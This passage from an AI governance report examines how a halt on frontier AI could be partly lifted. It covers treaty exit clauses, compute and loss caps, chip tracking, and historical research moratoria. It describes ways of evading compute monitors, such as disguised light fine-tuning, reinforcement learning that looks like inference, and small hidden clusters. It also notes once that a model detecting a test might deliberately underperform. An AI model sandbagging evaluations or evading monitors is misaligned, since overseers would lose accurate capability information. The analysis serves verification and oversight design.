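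The weak point is that an extension needs the members' agreement, so a country that wants the limits gone could reject every proposal and wait for them to expire. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, but that helps only if the group excludes the obstructive country. It would be safer to keep the cap in place until members agreed to raise it, though some governments might then refuse to sign.

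Five years is also a long time to leave a cap unchanged. If g is 3, the cap would by then allow the equivalent of 243 times the original limit, so the new organisation would be writing conditions for models far stronger than those the treaty first allowed.

Any member could leave the treaty because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. To choose that period, Finke imagined a country outside the treaty that had acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and was starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. Four months' notice would therefore let members leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

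The calculation assumes that members notice the construction when it begins. Even then, the other members would have only four months to respond to a departure. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

### The exit from the MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest that governments might lift its restrictions after alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and experts agreed that methods for aligning superintelligence worked. They would also want strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious global project under international monitoring.

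The procedure for changing the threshold is clearer than the conditions for doing so. The technical body can propose a new threshold, either the United States or China can veto it, and members hold a review conference every three years. Leaving is much harder than under Finke's plan, because a country must give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable.

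Critics who prefer slow AI development under an international deal complain that the agreement has no exit plan. Its defenders answer that the governing body can decide on an exit once developers produce credible safety cases, and that people will know more then than anyone drafting rules today. The agreement does provide a way to loosen its limits, but it doesn't tie increases to specific achievements, so a research group could solve an important alignment problem without knowing whether that would raise the limit even slightly. The critics also object that the agreement slows the safety research its exit depends on, because researchers could not study more capable models.

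A modest change would address part of the complaint. The agreement could specify the first increase and the conditions for it, and leave later increases to the technical body.

### Steps in loss instead of compute

Governments could partly avoid the problem of rising efficiency by limiting a measure of the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gave each correct next piece of text a probability of one half, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity, which is the same measure on another scale, would be 2. A lower loss means better predictions, so the limit would set a minimum loss, and each relaxation would lower that minimum.

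Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains how OpenAI's idea would work in steps. Each company would commit not to cross a shared limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that this limit, unlike a compute cap, would not loosen when someone found a more efficient way to pretrain (comment quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

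The drawback is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A company at the loss floor could therefore keep improving its models in post-training. A workable schedule would need a second limit, on post-training, and a shared set of secret test text to make companies' losses comparable.

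Another option is to raise the share of compute that companies may spend on improving capabilities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI.

### Fixed dates, tests and reversals

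Under a schedule of fixed dates, a cap might triple every January. Everyone can verify the date, but companies could exploit the schedule by stockpiling chips and training methods for January, and lobbyists would know when to press for a bigger step.

Fixed dates also assume a steady pace of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before. A step of 0.05 in loss would have taken more than two years at the old rate and takes about four months at the new one. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that OpenAI was applying two years of saved-up research and larger training runs at once. If so, the jump may not last, but a similar one could happen on the day a cap rises.

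Raising the limit when models pass set tests follows the danger more closely, but companies will work towards passing the tests whether or not that makes their models safer. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten target questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A company that could choose would prefer the first trial. The treaty should therefore fix the testers, the hours and the pass mark in advance, and require a minimum level of capability so that nobody can pass with a weak model. Opponents of a restart can also misuse the tests, by demanding a new one each time a developer passes the old one.

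Governments could also adopt a snapback, a rule that automatically returns the cap to its earlier level after a serious incident. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. Companies would have the opposite incentive, to hide incidents or blame them on users. One remedy would be to have outsiders investigate every incident, and to lower the cap by two steps if the company concealed the incident but only one step if it reported the incident promptly.

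Returning to the old cap would not fully reverse an increase. Suppose governments raise a cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and decide to reverse the increase a year later. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, developers could achieve three times as much with 10^24 FLOP as they could just before the increase, so governments would have to set the cap at about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP to restore the original limit. They would also need a rule for models that companies had trained under the higher cap, because a lower cap stops only new training.

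The MIRI agreement allows its technical body's director to tighten the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Either country could restore the looser limit by withholding approval. If the emergency limit stayed in force until both agreed to lift it, a country that wanted to resume would have to persuade the other.

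Dates, tests and reversals would be harder to game if they were combined. For example, the cap could rise at most once a year, by no more than threefold after adjusting for efficiency, and only if developers had passed the agreed tests. A serious incident would lower the cap by one step. Stockpiling would then gain a company little, because its next run could be only slightly more capable than its last. A staged incident would delay the restart but not end it.

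## Can inspectors tell permitted work from forbidden work?

Inspectors could probably identify large training runs in data centres they can enter, but they would struggle with small clusters, light retraining and research. A full halt makes their job easier, because any large training run is a breach whatever its purpose. Under a partial halt, they have to find out whether a busy data centre is serving customers, training an approved protein model or training a forbidden general one.

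### Counting and locating chips

Governments could already find out who owns most AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Finding the chips is harder. Epoch identified the buildings that house 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites.

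Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The table shows how a smaller site blends in and how long its chips would take to reach the MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

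| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | About 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 4 months |

The MIRI agreement would make countries declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Satellites reliably detect only clusters at least about 600 times that size, so governments would have to find smaller ones through sales records, compulsory reporting and police work. These tools exist, but they work only if the government wants to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner was actively hiding it.

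New chips are easier to track. Scher estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips mainly at the start of an agreement. They could later confirm a chip's location by visiting it or by timing its replies to trusted servers, since a distant chip cannot reply as fast as a near one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates visits as established but invasive, and timing as new but not invasive.

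### Gathering the chips in monitored data centres

Under the MIRI agreement, each country would have 120 days to bring its larger clusters into declared sites. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors could do much of the monitoring with existing tools. MIRI suggests sending inspectors to count the chips and look for tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras as part of its nuclear safeguards. Chips that securely report their own activity would reduce the need for visits, but Scher and colleagues think good versions are two to five years away.

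Military data centres are a political obstacle to inspection. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The MIRI agreement would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and less on visits by foreign inspectors.

An agreement also needs a way to investigate suspected hidden sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member has ever done so. The MIRI agreement would make such inspections even harder to arrange, because the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no country has to accuse another.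 That would help at monitored sites but could not reveal unmonitored ones.

### Telling training from inference

Two experiments suggest that inspectors can usually tell whether a chip is training a model without seeing the model or its data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses readings Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. It was right 98.2% of the time across nine kinds of chip. Training is hard to disguise because it involves both running the model and working out how to change its weights, and the second step takes about twice as much computation as the first. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

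The classifier's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it. It also mistook about 3% of other work for training, so if 1% of monitored activity were secret training, about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by comparing readings over longer periods.

A chip's owner might also falsify the readings, and Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on tamper-resistant hardware that nobody has yet built. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cables. Five seconds of readings let them separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

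The hardest disguise to detect was a mix of ordinary inference and light fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights. The detector caught 48–88% of unfamiliar examples, and at least 98% with a rule based on the brief dip in power when the weights change. The tested disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. The results are encouraging, but they come from a single H200 chip, and inspectors would need physical access to use the probe.

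For a partial restart, inspectors also need to know what a chip is training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that checking only totals, such as how much computing goes to training and how much to inference, will probably not be enough. Under the MIRI agreement, operators might have to declare each computing job, and inspectors would rerun some of them to check the declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, which could help reveal undeclared jobs. It does not address whether the declared jobs are allowed.

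### Confirming that only approved models run

Checking which model a chip is running is far from ready. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check limits on research, including restricting chips to approved models. Each chip would have to prove which model it was running, which is difficult with today's proprietary hardware and software. The closest precedent is the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. Regulators would also have to decide which models to approve, although no current test can establish the most a model can do.

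Inspectors could instead screen what people ask models to do. AI companies already do this to catch prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list of prohibited uses would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered every request would be much harder.

### Auditing people and research

Governments could start auditing people straight away by interviewing researchers, protecting and paying whistleblowers, and placing auditors inside AI companies. The US securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

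These methods could miss a small, loyal team, especially one working for its own government. They also carry political risks. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that every extra check may expose valuable secrets, and Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for repression.

### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because it consists largely of inference, in which the model attempts one task after another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, reports that generating the attempts takes most of the time. In a run described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a small group of machines updated the weights while a larger group generated attempts.

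A classifier watching one of the machines in the larger group would correctly classify the machine's work as inference. Limits on communication between servers might not help either. They can block ordinary training, in which chips exchange huge amounts of data, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that reinforcement learning needs little communication.

Inspectors could look for changes in the weights instead. The Mellum2 run sent updated weights back to the machines generating the attempts, because the method works best when the attempts come from the current model. If inspectors could confirm that the weights on inference machines never changed, they could make this kind of training much less effective. But of the possible checks on models, this one is the furthest from ready. Until it exists, a government that allows large-scale inference but bans reinforcement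 learning will depend heavily on auditors inside the company.

### A narrow model retrained for general use

Approval of a narrow model covers the weights that inspectors examined, but its owner could train it further. The danger depends on the model's original training. A model trained only on protein sequences has no language ability to recover, so turning it into a chatbot would probably take a large training run that inspectors could notice.

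A medical assistant built from a general language model is more worrying because it may still have most of that model's general abilities. Light fine-tuning might bring them out, and disguised light fine-tuning was the hardest to detect in both detection experiments. Under the MIRI agreement, a training run below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval anyway.

Inspectors should ask what a narrow model was built from, record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and require fresh approval if the weights change. Scher also suggests having outsiders test models for unexplained gains in ability. Such a gain would justify an investigation but would not prove a breach, and a model that detected the test might deliberately perform below its ability.

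### Efficiency research presented as safety research

A team might say that it is making small models safer while it looks for ways to train large ones with less compute. The team might be sincere, since one method can do both. Inspectors cannot use chip readings to distinguish the two kinds of work because the experiments could look identical.

The experiments can also be very small. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Under the MIRI agreement, clusters twice that size and training runs using ten times that much compute would go unmonitored.

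Inspectors would have to rely on research plans, auditors and AI systems that review code. Scher accepts that it is inherently hard to predict what research will lead to. Requiring researchers to register their plans would mainly prevent accidental breaches, though it would also make it harder for someone who skipped registration to claim ignorance.

It is easier to stop people from using a forbidden discovery than from making it. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors would reject any run above 10^22 FLOP that used an unapproved technique. Some important innovations can also be shown to work only in large experiments, which are easier to detect. But a secret project could still use a forbidden discovery on hidden chips, and a genuine safety technique that also saved computation would have to wait for official approval.

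### When running a model is dangerous

Inspectors can leave small clusters unmonitored only while existing models are safe to run. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, they have to monitor every cluster that could run it, and satellites could not find them all. *Beyond Training* adds that many small, scattered clusters could together do as much computation as one large site without attracting attention.

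Barnett warns that deleting the model would not solve the problem. Developers create many copies of a model's weights during ordinary training, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copy survives.

Models that can do AI research create the same difficulty even if they cannot cause a catastrophe directly. At present, a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, so inspectors have two ways to find it. Scher notes that once AI models can replace the experts, the project will need only chips. Companies already use their models heavily for AI research, so the need for experts is becoming a weaker safeguard.

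A partial restart could therefore produce a model that makes the limits impossible to enforce. Before allowing a more capable model to be trained, a government should ask whether inspectors could find every cluster able to run a stolen copy. If they could not, passing a safety test would be a weak reason to allow it.

### Which limits are easiest to check?

The table gives a rough ranking of the options, assuming that no existing model is dangerous to run.

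| What may resume | What inspectors must establish | Difficulty | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with all AI chips switched off | That declared chips have no power | Low | Hidden chips |
| Use of existing models only | That no chip is training | Moderate | Reinforcement learning, light fine-tuning |
| Training under a compute cap | The size of each run | Moderate | Runs spread across small clusters |
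| Work by one joint project | That nobody else is training | Moderate | Secret national projects |
| Work by licensed companies | What each company is doing | High | Forbidden work at an approved site |
| Use of new models after a waiting period | When training ended and what staff use each model for | High | Early use for AI research |
| Narrow systems | What a model can do and what it was built from | High | Later retraining |
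| General models without hazardous capabilities | That the capabilities are absent and stay absent | Very high | Cheap restoration |
| Non-agentic systems | How people and software use the answers | Very high | Programs that act on the answers |
| Safety research | What the results could also make possible | Very high | Gains in efficiency |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would require major investment. That is plausible for limits on large training runs in known data centres. Barnett is more cautious about chip monitoring, which has to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments.

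A government could begin with the limits that are easiest to check. It could allow work that is harder to check at only a few sites with resident inspectors, and keep the model weights there.

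## What happened when halted biological research was reopened in parts?

Halted biological research has reopened in parts at least three times in the United States, with very different results. Scientists stopped some genetic-engineering experiments in 1974, and within seven years most work in the field was exempt from special rules. In 2001 the government agreed to fund research on a fixed set of human embryonic stem cells, and it added no others until a new president changed the policy in 2009. In 2017 the government allowed the resumption of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but it suspended them again in 2025.

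### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The usual host was *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut, so some scientists feared that an altered strain could escape and spread a harmful gene.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant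 DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all observed the halt.

Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the halt. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution.

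| Risk | Example of permitted work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Adding DNA from most cold-blooded animals to bacteria | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
| Moderate | Adding DNA from mammals or animal viruses to bacteria | Low air pressure to keep germs in, usually with bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
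| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and waste |

Only some of the work halted by the 1974 letter could resume. Experiments with animal viruses were allowed under moderate precautions, but work with toxin genes stayed off limits, as did work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The new rules also restricted work that had not been halted. In 1974 the signatories had asked researchers only to think carefully before adding ordinary animal DNA to bacteria. After Asilomar, such work with mammal DNA required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria.

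Scientists had learned little about the hazards in those seven months, so the case for reopening rested mainly on a new precaution. Researchers at the meeting realised they could breed bacteria that barely survive outside a laboratory, and expected using these bacteria to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". They also agreed to start with strict limits and change them as they learned more.

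The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Donald Fredrickson, then NIH director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that scientists were by then feeling less bound by the voluntary agreement. At first, only researchers with NIH funding had to follow the guidelines. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies chose to comply.

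Within six months the guidelines clearly needed revising, but NIH took another two years to do it. NIH had expected the rules to evolve but had not included a procedure for changing them. Opponents of the research attacked how NIH was making its decisions, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the field, and two groups of plaintiffs sued. One lawsuit tried to block a safety test led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, but a court let it proceed. Their team put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice to see whether the virus could infect them that way. It did not, whether the mice received the bacteria by mouth or by injection.

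New guidelines took effect in January 1979, with a procedure for further changes. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists what followed:

- **January 1980:** NIH reduced the precautions for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain. Many researchers now had to notify only a local safety committee.
- **November 1980:** It reduced the precautions for other hosts too.
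- **July 1981:** It exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts.
- **April 1982:** It kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, and required review in advance for certain experiments.

Johnson estimates that about 80% of studies used K-12, so probably close to 80% were exempt in 1981, seven years after the halt began.

### Erosion or a response to evidence?

There are some reasons to suspect erosion. NIH regulated research that it also paid for, and the 1981 exemption began with a request from representatives of the local safety committees, which belonged to the institutions doing the work. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish all penalties for breaking them.

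But the advisory committee did not simply give researchers what they wanted. It referred Baltimore's proposal to a working group, which opposed making the rules voluntary, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory. It had gained six members who were not biologists, and it discussed each proposed change in public after at least 30 days' notice. The exemptions also followed the evidence fairly closely, starting with the strain that scientists knew best and had tested, while the most worrying experiments still needed approval.

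So the relaxations were mostly a sound response to evidence, and some could have come sooner. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted the first rules had not consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The limits then stayed in place after they were no longer justified, because NIH had no agreed way to loosen them. Critics of the MIRI agreement who want its exit conditions written in advance could cite those thirty months as support.

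The guidelines have lasted much longer than most of their restrictions. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed a successor that would cover all biological hazards and remove paperwork for low-risk work. The exemptions of the 1980s never became a full resumption, because NIH kept a system that could tighten the rules again.

### Making pathogens more dangerous, 2014 to 2026

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, usually to learn how it might evolve and to prepare vaccines. After two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers voluntarily halted such work for about a year from 2012. In 2014 US federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and that October the government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function experiments.

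The 2014 halt covered only experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more contagious among them through the air. Instrument Business Outlook reported that the halt did not cover naturally occurring viruses, and that officials only encouraged a voluntary pause for privately funded work and projects that already had government money.

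The halt stopped 21 projects. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said that 10 of them, on flu or MERS, later received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Those 10 could therefore resume before the halt ended. An agency could grant an exception if it judged the work urgent for public health or national security. Exceptions were reasonable for some of the MERS projects, which adapted the virus to mice so that researchers could test treatments. But the head of the agency that was funding the work decided whether to grant one.

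The government lifted the halt in December 2017, after three years. Lifting it required a new review procedure, not a finding that the experiments were safe. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) says an expert panel would assess the safety, benefits and ethics of proposals involving enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The procedure applied only to projects involving such pathogens, and funding agencies decided which ones to send to the panel. By 2022 the panel had reviewed only three projects.

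A revised 2024 policy was meant to tighten oversight, but Reason (2025) notes that it still let agencies like NIH decide which experiments deserved tougher scrutiny, and that the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. By then the COVID-19 pandemic had made the research much more controversial because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a second halt. NIH ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries of concern, such as China, and suspended funding for the rest until a new policy was ready. The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

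This halt was wider than the first. It covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article on the policy. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is a less obvious pandemic threat than flu. Some of the suspended antibody research had no direct connection with a pathogen.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2017 procedure and divides the halted work in two. Federal agencies may not fund research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more contagious, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might produce such an outcome can resume after review by a single independent body, which should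 normally take no more than 90 days. The reviewers only make recommendations, and the funding agency decides.

Researchers must first classify their own proposals. The reviewers can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers classify as harmless, and an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a violation. These checks are much stronger than those of 2014. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a country or organisation of concern, so a researcher could use federal money to design a more dangerous virus with AI, but not to build it.

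The 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026. They can't resume until agencies issue their guidance and the review body is operating. The policy, dated 20 July, allows 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

Even some supporters of strict controls are unhappy with the new wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, told reporters that agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology fears the wording will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

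After twelve years of argument, there is still no agreement on how dangerous the research is, partly because accidents of this kind are rare. Suppose that a laboratory doing such work lets a dangerous virus escape once in 1,000 years on average. Ten laboratories could then work for ten years and still have about a 90% chance of no escape. A clean record would therefore do little to show whether the true risk was that high or ten times lower. Nobody can settle the question by experiment, because that would mean releasing the virus. As a result, the government has changed its position more in response to accidents, a pandemic and elections than to research results.

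### Embryonic stem cells, 2001 to 2009

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any kind of tissue. Scientists first isolated them in 1998, with private money, from embryos left over from fertility treatment. Isolating the cells destroys the embryo, which many Americans consider the taking of a human life. Since 1996 Congress had forbidden federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and people disagreed about whether the government could pay for later work on the cells.

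On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise under which the government would fund research only on embryonic stem-cell lines (populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory) that already existed. Bush argued that because the embryos used to create those lines had already been destroyed, federal money would not encourage anyone to destroy more.

Bush said that more than 60 such lines existed, and NIH later counted 78 that met the conditions. Only about 21 became available to researchers. Some of the others failed to grow, and some owners never released theirs. The usable lines had also grown in contact with mouse cells, which made them less suitable for treating patients. Over the following years, researchers learned to create better lines but could not use federal money to study them.

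A restart that permitted only existing AI models would have a similar weakness. Some of the permitted models would turn out to be useless and the rest would become outdated, so the list would be less generous than it first looked. A government considering such a rule should count the models that people can use, rather than all those that qualify.

The 2001 limit applied only to federal money. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, and a Harvard laboratory used private funds to create 17 new lines. Universities with both federal and other funding had to keep the two separate, sometimes by buying a second set of equipment. Research continued, but it was more expensive and depended more on where a scientist worked.

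Congress voted to loosen the limit in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both bills. The limit ended after seven and a half years because the presidency changed hands. President Barack Obama revoked it in March 2009. Scientists had shown by then that newer lines were useful, but the objection had never been about that. NIH then opened funding to newer lines from embryos left over after fertility treatment, if the donors had given proper consent, and approved the first 13 that December. The older ban on paying for the destruction of embryos remained.

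### What separates the three cases

| | Recombinant DNA | Enhanced pathogens | Embryonic stem cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could small tests settle the dispute? | Largely | No | No, because it was moral |
| Who judged? | NIH, advised by a committee that met in public | Funding agencies, with outside review of some projects; presidents | Presidents |
| Did the limit bind private work? | No, but most companies complied | No | No |
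| What happened to the limit? | It loosened in steps as evidence came in | The government lifted it, then imposed a wider one | It stayed fixed until a new president ended it |

The first row probably explains most of the difference. Researchers could give altered K-12 to mice and learn something that applied to thousands of later experiments with the same strain. Some worries about AI can be tested similarly. Testers can measure how much a particular model helps a novice in a laboratory, and the result remains useful for as long as people use that model with the same tools. Loss of control is more like the enhanced viruses, because a test realistic enough to settle the question might cause the harm. A stronger successor may also fail in new ways, whereas K-12 stayed the same across experiments.

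The people overseeing the research also needed relevant expertise and control over which projects they reviewed, as well as independence. The 1976 rules were too strict because their drafters lacked the right expertise, and after 2017 few projects reached the expert panel because agencies decided which ones to send. An AI regulator would need specialists from outside the field, such as computer security experts, and the power to choose its own cases.

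These precedents help least with private work. In all three cases the government relied mainly on conditions attached to its funding, which had force because it paid for so much of the research. None of the twelve recombinant-DNA bills became law, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. Frontier AI companies pay for their own training runs. Some companies voluntarily followed the NIH guidelines in the 1970s, but those precautions let them continue their work. A limit that stopped an AI company from training its next model would cost the company far more, so a government would need a law to enforce the limit.

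## Did the exceptions in past international bans grow?

Some exceptions in past international bans grew, while others stayed level or shrank almost to nothing. Under the ozone treaty, one grew and another shrank. A partial restart of AI development would consist of exceptions to a continuing halt, so it would risk exemption creep, in which an exception grows until it covers much of what governments wanted to stop.

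Four bans offer evidence on how exceptions grow: those on nuclear tests, commercial whaling, the ivory trade and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Unlike the American research halts, each needed many governments to agree, and there are figures for what countries did under the exceptions. These cases probably make exceptions look more troublesome than they usually are, because exceptions that caused no argument attract fewer studies.

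### Nuclear tests moved underground

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests if no radioactive debris left the country. Other countries could detect an explosion in the air from a distance, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake, and the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. The treaty's text, as reproduced in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, included the aim of a later treaty banning underground tests too. That treaty took another 33 years.

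The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 600 tests by all countries up to the end of 1963 and 1,456 since. Its figures imply that the three original members had carried out about 136 underground tests by the end of 1963. They carried out another 1,199 afterwards. But counting tests of every kind, they had tested at a similar rate before the treaty. They averaged 45 a year from 1951 to 1963, despite a voluntary halt of almost three years, and 41 a year from 1964 to 1992.

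Whether this was a failure depends on which of the treaty's aims matters more: ending radioactive contamination or ending weapons testing altogether. The treaty did well on contamination. According to the United Nations, a fully contained underground explosion releases negligible fallout, although some tests leaked. The treaty did little to end testing, because weapons designers could learn most of what they needed underground.

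A later limit on the size of tests made little difference to their number. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground weapons tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. All countries together averaged 62 tests a year in the decade before that agreement and 54 in the decade after.

The underground exception also covered "peaceful" explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals or releasing natural gas. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120 of these and the United States 27. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised the benefits of such explosions to countries without nuclear weapons but forbade those countries from building the devices.

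India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had joined the 1963 treaty but did not break it, because the explosion was underground. A peaceful nuclear explosive works the same way as a bomb, so outsiders could not check India's claim by technical means. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

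Large-scale testing ended with the Cold War. Russia halted its tests in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibited all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. The treaty has not entered into force, but the tally records no test by any country since North Korea's in September 2017.

### Whales killed for science

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) set the limit for commercial catches at zero from the 1985/86 season, with three main exceptions:

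- **Scientific permits.** The 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its own citizens to kill whales for research, in whatever numbers it chooses. It also tells them to process the carcasses, so they can sell the meat.
- **Objections.** A member that formally objects to a decision in time does not have to follow it. Norway objected to the moratorium and still hunts.
- **Subsistence.** Indigenous communities may hunt within limits that the IWC sets.

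The table is based on the IWC's *Total catches*, which counts each Antarctic season under the year in which it began.

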